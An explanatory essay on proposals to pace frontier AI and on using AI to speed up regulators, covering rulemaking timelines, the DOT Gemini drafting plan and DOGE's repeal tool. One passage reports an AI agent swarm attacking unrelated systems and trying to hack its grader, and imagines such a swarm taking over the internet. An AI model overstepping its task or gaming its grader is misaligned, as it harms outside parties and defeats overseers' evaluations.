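# Using AI to speed up the institutions that are meant to pace AI

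## Pacing AI and the proposal to speed up institutions

Pacing AI means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. It differs from a pause, in which companies would stop developing more capable systems. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also pointed out that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Stephanie Chan, a Google research scientist who signed, added that AI might progress "far more quickly than societies and states can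 adapt."

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it, which is closely related to pacing. He discusses it alongside two other abilities, developing new capabilities safely and judging how risky they are. Restraint depends on judging risk, since it is of little use to people who cannot tell when it is needed.

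Most of the work would fall to legislatures, regulators, courts and evaluators. Legislatures pass the statutes that bind AI companies. Regulators turn statutes into detailed requirements and grant or withhold approval, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with aircraft. Courts settle disputes about those requirements and hold companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Evaluators test models and inspect their developers' safety practices. Some evaluators are public bodies and others are private, such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). An institution's adaptation speed is how quickly it notices a change, decides what to do, acts, and corrects its mistakes.

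### Slow policy and fast AI

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that by the time of the essay they wrote most of the code the big AI companies used. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He worries that the policy measures then getting under way were at least a year behind the technology.

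Amodei sees some value in the slowness, because governments hold serious powers and he thinks they should usually not use them hastily. Some of the delay in lawmaking is therefore deliberate, which complicates any plan to remove it.

Lack of knowledge also makes the timing harder. The Collingridge dilemma, as Amodei summarises it, is that people can seldom anticipate a technology's impacts until it is too late to manage them easily. A legislature that acts early has to guess at harms nobody has yet seen. If it waits for evidence, firms and users will have built the technology into their work, and changing course will be much harder. Amodei writes that Anthropic faced the problem of regulating early in 2023 and 2024. The company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or misbehave on its own in dangerous ways, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how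 best to test for them. A detailed law written then might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore settled for backing transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), reasoning that if developers had to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, later legislators would know better which risks to target.

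By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, above all with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities exposed serious cybersecurity risks. He now wanted binding rules modelled on the FAA's. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favouritism. In the legislative framework released with the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also asked that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. These rules would restrict the release of models. Three months later, Amodei called for slowing development itself.

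### Amodei's pacing proposals and Anthropic's delay

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he believed had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was harmed and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same poor alignment (failure to act as people intend) might be able to take over the entire internet.

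People proposed slowing AI as early as 2023, but Amodei thought then that the idea made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, so researchers had little to study. He now thinks researchers can study these behaviors in current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

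Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would prevent this. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The plan is mainly meant to let safety work keep up with AI. Amodei also mentions time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing, but gives it much less space.

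Institutions have a larger part in the third essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. It outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a markedly more capable new model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially. To pace the frontier as a whole, the government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei wanted the federal law to serve as "a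 floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also held that a company that obeys the new law should still be liable in court for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He continued to reject a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

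Along with the essay came a list of things Anthropic had done or was doing voluntarily. It had put off the pretraining of its next frontier model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The fullest inventory comes from Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*:

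- Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the internal use of one model pending more tests.
- It would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before applying that model to capabilities research.
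- Smaller-scale research would continue, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.
- The company would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by January did not satisfy it.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran the measures through the forecasting model of his group, the AI Futures Project, and got smaller numbers. If Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly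 all white-collar work by about four. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, so their rough size matters more than the exact values. A few extra months would help a safety team but do little for a legislature that may need years.

AI development is also speeding up. METR, which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR attributed much of the change to help from AI itself.

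### Slowing AI, speeding up institutions, or both

There are two ways to close the gap between fast AI and slow institutions. One is to slow AI, which lengthens the time between the first solid evidence of a danger and the point at which it becomes hard to control. The other is to speed up institutions, so that they get more done in the time available. Most writers on the subject want some of both, in different proportions. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked in one sentence for both the option to gain time and stronger oversight. Lifland mainly wants to slow AI. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He doubts that a year or two, even with AI helping the safety researchers, would be enough to make superintelligent systems safe. Others dispute who should decide when to slow down. *Who Should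 Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to leaving that decision to the companies.

Amodei wants stricter control of AI models, but for the things AI will help invent, such as drugs, he worries more that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss dangers. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, and Amodei expects AI to add many more candidates to that process. He asks agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept new methods, such as computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, so that they can adopt them as soon as the methods work.

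*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), which the research organisation Forethought published in April, makes a broader case for faster government. It argues that the US federal government was adopting AI more slowly than private firms. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Civilian agencies did report more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023. All these figures are now old, but Vaintrob's reasons for expecting the gap to grow are less dated. Agencies have few technical staff, convoluted procurement and outdated computer systems, and their employees gain little by trying something new. In addition, if AI capabilities grow faster than linearly, a government that stays the same number of months behind industry falls further behind in capability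 every year.

Vaintrob thinks governments need to start adopting AI now, for three reasons. First, rapid change will make events harder to understand and give agencies more work. Agencies will need tools they have already learned to use, and buying systems, training staff and vetting specialists all take time. She imagines standards bodies that test new AI systems rapidly, and legislative software that checks a bill against existing statutes and looks for compromises among the groups it affects. Second, she worries about democratic control, because companies that use AI well will gain money and political influence, and a government without its own expertise will depend on the firms it is supposed to supervise. Third, an agency that has put off AI for years may adopt it in a hurry after a crisis, with little testing, when the systems are more dangerous and fewer suppliers remain to bargain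 with.

Vaintrob gives nearly equal weight to the dangers of adopting AI too quickly. Whoever controls a government's AI systems might use them to subvert its decisions. Agencies might sacrifice reliability for efficiency where errors are catastrophic, as when automated military systems escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and hurry their own. Government demand would also draw more investment into AI development, so helping the government catch up with AI could speed up AI development and leave society less time to prepare. She concludes that it makes little sense to be for or against speed in general, since nobody can set the rate of adoption across the whole government. She favours measures that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and building automatic checks into the systems that agencies deploy.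 She also grants that how well a government responds depends on more than its use of AI. Poor judgement among leaders, polarisation and short-sighted incentives also matter, and her argument does not show that AI would fix any of them.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the picture of fast AI and slow society at a more basic level in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. The essay builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which compared AI with electricity and the internet. The new essay, which also announces a research organisation called STABL, charts opinion on two axes: how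 seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. The three argue that many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower capability growth as the main protection. People in the opposite corner defend existing institutions and treat them as fixed. The quadrant the essay calls missing, or at least thinly populated, is for people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

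Kapoor and colleagues also use drug trials as an example. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases overlook the years that clinical trials take, while those who correctly identify this bottleneck tend not to ask, as Kapoor and colleagues do, whether testing could become faster, for instance through simulation. On this practical matter they are close to Amodei, but they disagree with him about what the danger is and how to address it. They argue that if AI's effects arrive at the speed of organisational change, institutions have more time than they would if those effects kept pace with capabilities. More effort should then go into reform and resilience, the ability of society to absorb shocks, than into slowing AI. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their argument is most convincing for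 effects that depend on hospitals or firms adopting AI. The bottlenecks give less protection against cyberattacks, which do not require the victims to adopt AI.

### The benchmark rule and the five means

The policy writer Anton Leicht puts the idea that institutions should set the limit for AI most clearly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as going faster when we are comfortable with security and resilience and slowing down when further acceleration "would overwhelm our institutions". The strict version of this is the benchmark rule, under which AI may advance only as fast as institutions can adapt. Leicht complains that no one yet knows what pacing would mean in operation. The strict version is no easier to apply, since it requires comparable measures of AI's progress and of how fast institutions adapt. Even so, people who accept the rule and want the benefits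 of AI soon have a motive to make institutions faster.

Five ways to speed up the institutions meant to pace AI have attracted particular interest. The first three rely mostly on large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to analyse and produce it.

- AI-assisted drafting: officials use language models to write or revise bills, regulations and reports.
- Automated policy analysis: software sorts through laws, evidence and public comments and estimates what a policy would do.
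- Simulated publics: a language model answers questions as if it were many members of a population, before officials ask real people or in place of asking them.
- Regulatory sandboxes: firms test products under supervision for a limited time, often with guidance or relaxed rules, while the regulator watches and learns.
- Sunset clauses: a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

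The circularity worry is an objection to combining these means with the benchmark rule. If AI makes institutions faster, the rule allows faster AI, even if the institutions' judgment and legitimacy, which the limit was meant to protect, have not improved. Judgment is the quality of their decisions, including how they weigh values and handle uncertainty. Legitimacy is the standing of those decisions with the people they bind, which depends on fair procedure, participation and accountable decision-makers.

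## Adaptation speed and the stages AI can shorten

Adaptation speed depends on the time between the appearance of a danger, such as a new way to misuse AI models, and the point when a response that works is in force. If the first response fails, the time spent repairing it counts too. An institution can increase its throughput, the number of decisions it makes in a year, without adapting any faster. For example, an agency that finishes 20 rules a year, each after four years of work, could hire a second team of the same size and finish 40 a year, but each rule would still take four years. Output, the number of documents an institution produces in a year, is an even weaker guide to speed, because an agency can publish more reports without deciding anything.

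### How long a rule takes

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, studied 16 major or otherwise significant federal rules for *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Pahlka (2024), a former US deputy chief technology officer, cites this average when she warns that if agencies had to consult the public in the same way before using AI, the delay would be "a death sentence".

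Other estimates of how long rulemaking takes are shorter. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports the advocacy group Public Citizen's finding that economically significant rules (generally those affecting the economy by $100 million or more a year) took about two and a half years from their first listing in the government's regulatory agenda. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), they took almost four years. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days from the first agenda notice to the final rule, excluding litigation. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) describes a study by Yackee and Yackee that found a median of 12 months from the announced draft.

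These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different sets of rules and are measured from different starting points. They all understate how long adaptation takes, because none is measured from when the problem began. Officials told GAO that the early work on a rule is of indeterminate length and is sometimes a major part of the process, and that staff may have worked on related issues years before a rulemaking formally began. A binding rule on frontier AI would probably be expensive and contested, and so take closer to four years.

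### The stages of a regulatory change

The table divides one regulatory change into eight stages, but in practice some of them repeat. An American agency, for example, drafts, analyses and seeks approval once for the proposed rule and again for the final one.

| Stage | What happens | What mainly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Staff, petitioners or legislators spot a problem | Attention, access to information, and whether any harm has appeared yet |
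| Gathering evidence | The agency collects data and compares options | Labour where the evidence exists; waiting where it does not |
| Drafting | Lawyers, economists and specialists write the rule and its justification | Labour |
| Consultation | The public comments and the agency answers | Law for the comment period; labour for reading and answering |
| Internal review | Managers, other agencies and the White House approve or change the text | Politics, and how many people must agree |
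| Litigation | Opponents challenge the rule in court | Court procedure and judges' time |
| Implementation | The agency hires, buys systems and inspects; firms comply | Labour, budgets, and hiring and procurement rules |
| Correction | The agency learns what went wrong and amends the rule | Waiting for results, then most of the earlier stages again |

AI can help most where progress is limited by how much work staff can do. This includes drafting, where the US Department of Transportation plans to use it, and much of the reading in the evidence and consultation stages. It can also help staff notice problems sooner by searching incident reports. It helps much less where the evidence does not yet exist. This was the case when Anthropic considered regulation in 2023, so faster analysis would have made little difference.

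Some delays are required by law. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to collect new information must first notify the public, invite comments and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The act would normally apply to a federal rule requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. Officials told GAO that this act and the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires agencies to examine the effects of their rules on small organisations, took more of their resources than the requirements added since 2003. A language model can help write the supporting documents, but the agency must still publish the notice and wait for comments and approval.

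Congress can remove such steps without AI. In another review, GAO examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. For 84 of them, the agencies cited a statute that allowed or required them to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for a proposal. Without a proposal, the public could not comment before the rule was issued. Agencies often asked for comments afterwards but did not always respond to them.

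Internal review is harder to classify. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) generally has 90 days to review a significant draft, and typically takes about two and a half months, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026). Edolphus Towns, then chair of the House oversight committee, thought this review explained much of the delay. In a letter to the White House budget director, Towns (2009) noted that in GAO's cases the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules OIRA does not review, averaged about one year, while the EPA averaged five and a half and the Food and Drug Administration seven. The comparison is weak because it rests on four rules per agency, and two full 90-day reviews would add only six months, although informal talks with OIRA may add more. The reviews also changed 10 of the 12 rules that went through them, including the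 regulatory text of five.

Pahlka traces delay to a deeper cause, the number of people who must sign off. Under the federal information security law, a software team is supposed to choose the safeguards that suit its system from a list of about 300. In practice, she writes, teams have to implement all 300, because managers who lack the expertise to judge a shorter list will not risk approving one. This can add months or years. Speeding up the paperwork would not make those managers more willing to approve a shorter list.

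Implementation has similar limits. In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (Pahlka, 2024), her Senate testimony, Pahlka said that hiring willing technologists could easily take nine months or longer. She also described California's unemployment insurance programme, which had close to 10,000 pages of regulations and a claims processor who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years at the agency. Pahlka wants governments to use AI to propose drastic simplifications of such rules, though only legislators can enact them. She warns against using AI merely to cope with the rules, because they could then grow so complex that algorithms deal with one another and people are no longer involved.

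### How much one faster stage can save

If AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest limits the gain. Let f be the share of the total time that AI accelerates and k the factor by which it accelerates that share. The whole process then becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a rulemaking takes 48 months and drafting accounts for 12 of them, f is 0.25. The 12 months are illustrative, because GAO found that agencies kept little data on how long each requirement took. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, the 12 months shrink to 1.2 and the total falls to 37.2 months, a speed-up of 1.29. Even if drafting took no time, 36 months would remain, so faster drafting alone can't produce a speed-up of more than 1.33.

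Making drafting a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster would save only about one more month. A modest improvement across more stages would save more time. If AI could make 30 of the 48 months of work three times faster, the total would drop to 28 months, a speed-up of 1.71 times. A government that wants to adapt faster should therefore look first at how much of the process its AI tools can speed up.

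GAO's timelines allow a rough check with real durations. An air tour safety rule took 1.75 years from initiation to the published proposal and another 3.33 years to the final rule. If AI had eliminated all the time before the proposal, the process would have been 1.53 times as fast. For a rule on human space flight, which took 0.92 years before the proposal and one year after it, the same calculation gives 1.92. Both figures are generous estimates of AI's effect, because the time before a proposal also includes evidence gathering and official approvals.

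The formula holds only if faster drafting leaves the other stages unchanged and the rule works the first time. If the 48-month process never failed, but courts struck down 29 per cent of the rules from the 37.2-month process and the agency had to start again, the faster process would save no time on average.

### What happened in software

Software developers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than governments did, and their work also passes through writing, review and release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub, matching each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180 per cent. The number of projects rose by 50 per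 cent and releases by only 30 per cent. Four large app marketplaces received more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the later steps, such as reviewing code and launching products, which people still do. AI-written code is, in their account, a poor substitute for that effort. In their model, even unlimited automation of the early steps yields a finite gain, as in the formula above. They caution that the figures may not apply to other fields. Software is the most advanced application of generative AI so far, so government may well gain less.

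A single company can rearrange its work more freely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that did. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting. Ten months later, the monthly number per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share of changes that developers later reversed had not increased. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so they cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

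The load on each reviewer doubled because the company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance.

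The steady reversal rate is encouraging for people who want to automate government work, though it wouldn't reflect defects that surface slowly. The company was also close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The gain was small and statistically insignificant in code repositories created before 2022, which is discouraging for agencies that mostly amend old laws. An agency also has less freedom to let software approve work where a statute assigns the decision to an official.

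### More for institutions to process

AI also gives institutions more work. Some of it is welcome, such as reviewing the additional drug candidates that Amodei expects to reach regulators. But language models that help an agency write a rule also let everyone else write comments, complaints and lobbying letters about it with almost no effort.

Researchers showed this with models far weaker than today's. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid health programme. He submitted them to the federal consultation, where they made up more than half of the comments received, and later withdrew them. People he tested could not tell them from human comments better than chance. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students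 and some by the model GPT-3. Legislators answered the machine-written emails almost as often as the students'. These experiments show that officials can mistake such text for constituents' letters, but they don't measure how much of it officials now receive.

An agency has to consider the comments the public submits, however many there are, and either change the rule or explain why it didn't. In the 48-month example, suppose that reading and answering comments took six months. If AI tripled this work and the staff stayed the same, the stage would take 18 months. The total would be 49.2 months, slightly longer than the original 48, even though drafting was ten times faster. Tools that sort comments can save some of this time. They can easily group identical form letters, but a model can word every letter differently, and a few of the letters may contain a new and valid point.

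### Compared with the pace of AI

The growth of METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of how fast AI is advancing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The doubling time is more certain than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect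 the doubling time.

At that rate, a 48-month rulemaking spans about 13 doublings. Making the drafting ten times faster saves 10.8 months, or three doublings, and leaves about ten. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into more danger or more work for regulators. Still, faster AI progress could easily cancel a one-off gain in government speed. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 2.8, the shortened process would again span about 13 doublings.

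## Laws and regulations drafted with AI

Drafting takes a lot of labour, so it is an obvious place for governments to start using language models. A proposed American regulation has two parts. The regulatory text would enter the Code of Federal Regulations and bind people. The preamble, which is usually much longer, explains why the agency wants the change, which statute allows it and what it would cost. The final rule has the same two parts, but its preamble must also answer the public's comments.

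### How a drafting system works

A drafting system built on a language model typically works in five steps.

1. Instructions: an official describes the rule's purpose, the statute behind it and the sections it would change. Standing instructions, known as a system prompt, apply to every request and may tell the model to flag uncertainty or to cite only the documents it receives.
2. Retrieval: software searches a collection of statutes, earlier rules, court decisions and studies, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Without them the model has to rely on its training, which is often a poor guide to specific facts.
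3. Generation: the model writes the text piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. Chance plays a part, so the same request can produce different drafts.
4. Checking: staff or software confirm that each cited source exists and supports the sentence, that cross-references lead to the right sections, and that the draft includes the analyses the law demands.
5. Human editing: officials correct the draft, settle the policy questions in it and take responsibility for the result.

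The quality of a rule drafted with AI depends heavily on which legal texts the system retrieves. In *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, Silver gives an example from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where he used to write rules. The bureau is considering repealing a provision that bans lenders from tying loan officers' pay to interest rates and other loan terms. If it simply deleted the provision, a far stricter statute would automatically apply. A system that retrieved only the regulation could write a fluent repeal that left lenders worse off.

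The instructions officials give a model can also spoil a draft. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an essay for the Harvard Journal on Legislation, Ascher (2026) warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear. A model may take for granted, for the rest of the conversation, a premise that an official mentions in passing. Ascher, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, advises officials to ask for counterarguments before asking for a conclusion, to ask the same question several times, and to show reviewers the prompts along with the draft. Varying answers reveal uncertainty. He also takes agreement between answers as a reason for confidence, but it is a fairly weak one, because the answers rely on the same training data and retrieved documents and may repeat the same mistake.

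### The Transportation Department's plan

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that DOT planned to draft such rules with Gemini, Google's language model. More than 100 employees, including division heads, senior lawyers and rule-writers, had attended a demonstration in December 2025. Daniel Cohen, a department lawyer, had told colleagues the demonstration would show AI's "potential to revolutionize the way we draft rulemakings".

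One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations, and staff the rest. Two remembered him saying that it could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds. He asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which returned something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member, however, said that it appeared to lack the regulatory text, which is the wording of the rule itself.

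The presenter was not very concerned about quality. He reportedly described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", and he expected staff to catch any false statements. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product".

At a meeting in January, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a goal of going from the first idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House's regulatory review office (OIRA), in 30 days. He thought this was possible because Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to notes of the meeting, he said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ. We want good enough," and "We're flooding the zone." The 30 days would not include OIRA's review or any later stages.

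"Good enough" is a defensible standard for some rules, because many are routine and a safety rule that arrives years late leaves people unprotected in the meantime. But Zerzan's quoted remarks do not distinguish routine corrections from safety standards, which worried his staff. They told ProPublica that rule-writers must know the subject and the existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. DOT also had fewer people to catch errors, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

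Zerzan called DOT the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one described the talk as marketing.

### What DOT has done since

According to a staff member briefed on the matter, DOT had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished when ProPublica's article appeared. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this rule, or any other written with AI, has since been published. US agencies now use AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings, according to an abstract by Bridget Dooling, a law professor and former OIRA official, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

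In July the department's deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said that AI was making its rulemaking "faster, more effective". As an example, he cited digesting the tens of thousands of comments that complicated rules attract (Washington Technology, *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives*, 2026). He said DOT now produced software in 18 weeks instead of 18 months, but gave no figure for rules. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) likewise found that agencies were using or testing AI mainly on comments.

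Meanwhile, the U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) has made its most expensive rules slower to write. *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a final rule that took effect in May, adds procedures such as an extra public notice and formal hearings for rules that cost the economy $100 million or more a year. DOT expects these procedures to improve its rules with little delay. In some cases, reading comments faster would also save little time. DOT proposed this rule in May 2025, received 18 comments, most of them favourable, and published the final version more than 11 months later.

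An internal AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires more care than the December demonstration suggested. A qualified employee must review and validate AI results used in a final departmental document, but the policy sets no minimum review time. The system will keep prompts and outputs for seven days and then destroy them. Staff must first copy any official records into another system, so the prompts used to draft a rule will survive only if someone classifies them as records. The published policy is dated 26 August but still gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026".

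### DOGE's plan to repeal half of all regulations

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, proposed using an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal rules and find those the law did not require. It aimed to eliminate half of them by January 2026. AI would also draft the repeal documents and analyse public comments. The Washington Post obtained a presentation outlining the plan that July, according to The Independent.

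According to the presentation, the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, and had written "100% of deregulations" at the CFPB. A HUD employee told the Post that the tool had reported in several places that a regulation went beyond its statute, and that it had sometimes misread the language (reprinted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*). FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents in which DOGE presented elimination to HUD's staff as "the default case". An employee who disagreed with the tool would therefore have had to argue for keeping the rule.

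DOGE estimated that repealing one section normally took 36 hours of staff time and that AI would cut this to 2.4 hours, a saving of 93 per cent. Silver doubts the 36 hours more than the saving. The estimate was supposed to cover the whole rulemaking process, yet seven lawyers and economists had worked nearly full-time for more than a year, roughly 12,000 hours in total, on the CFPB rule on loan officers' pay. Silver accepts that a much smaller team could write a repeal, but even if that took a tenth of the effort, DOGE's baseline would be too low by a factor of more than 30. If the baseline leaves out most of the work, the 93 per cent saving applies only to the part DOGE counted.

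Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the wave of repeals DOGE had expected to send to OIRA in the autumn had not appeared by early 2026. The tool's decisions at HUD were at most a first step, because an agency generally has to write a new regulation to repeal an old one. The whole process typically takes a year (Government Executive, 2025).

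A DOGE associate also developed a tool called SweetREX. Skerry describes it in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* as a single system for choosing rules to repeal, drafting the proposal, analysing comments and drafting the final rule, with the agency deciding how much human oversight to use. HUD has not confirmed using it.

Searching with AI is easier to defend than automatic drafting. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* supports using AI to look through the federal code for duplication and departures from statute, so that staff know where to concentrate. A false alarm at this stage wastes some of a lawyer's time, whereas overlooked errors in a final rule can get the rule thrown out, a risk the foundation also warns about.

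### Drafting schemes elsewhere

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious foreign scheme. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to link federal and local laws with court rulings and government data and use AI to suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. The Emirates have no elected legislature that can block a federal law, so a quickly drafted law faces fewer obstacles there than in most democracies.

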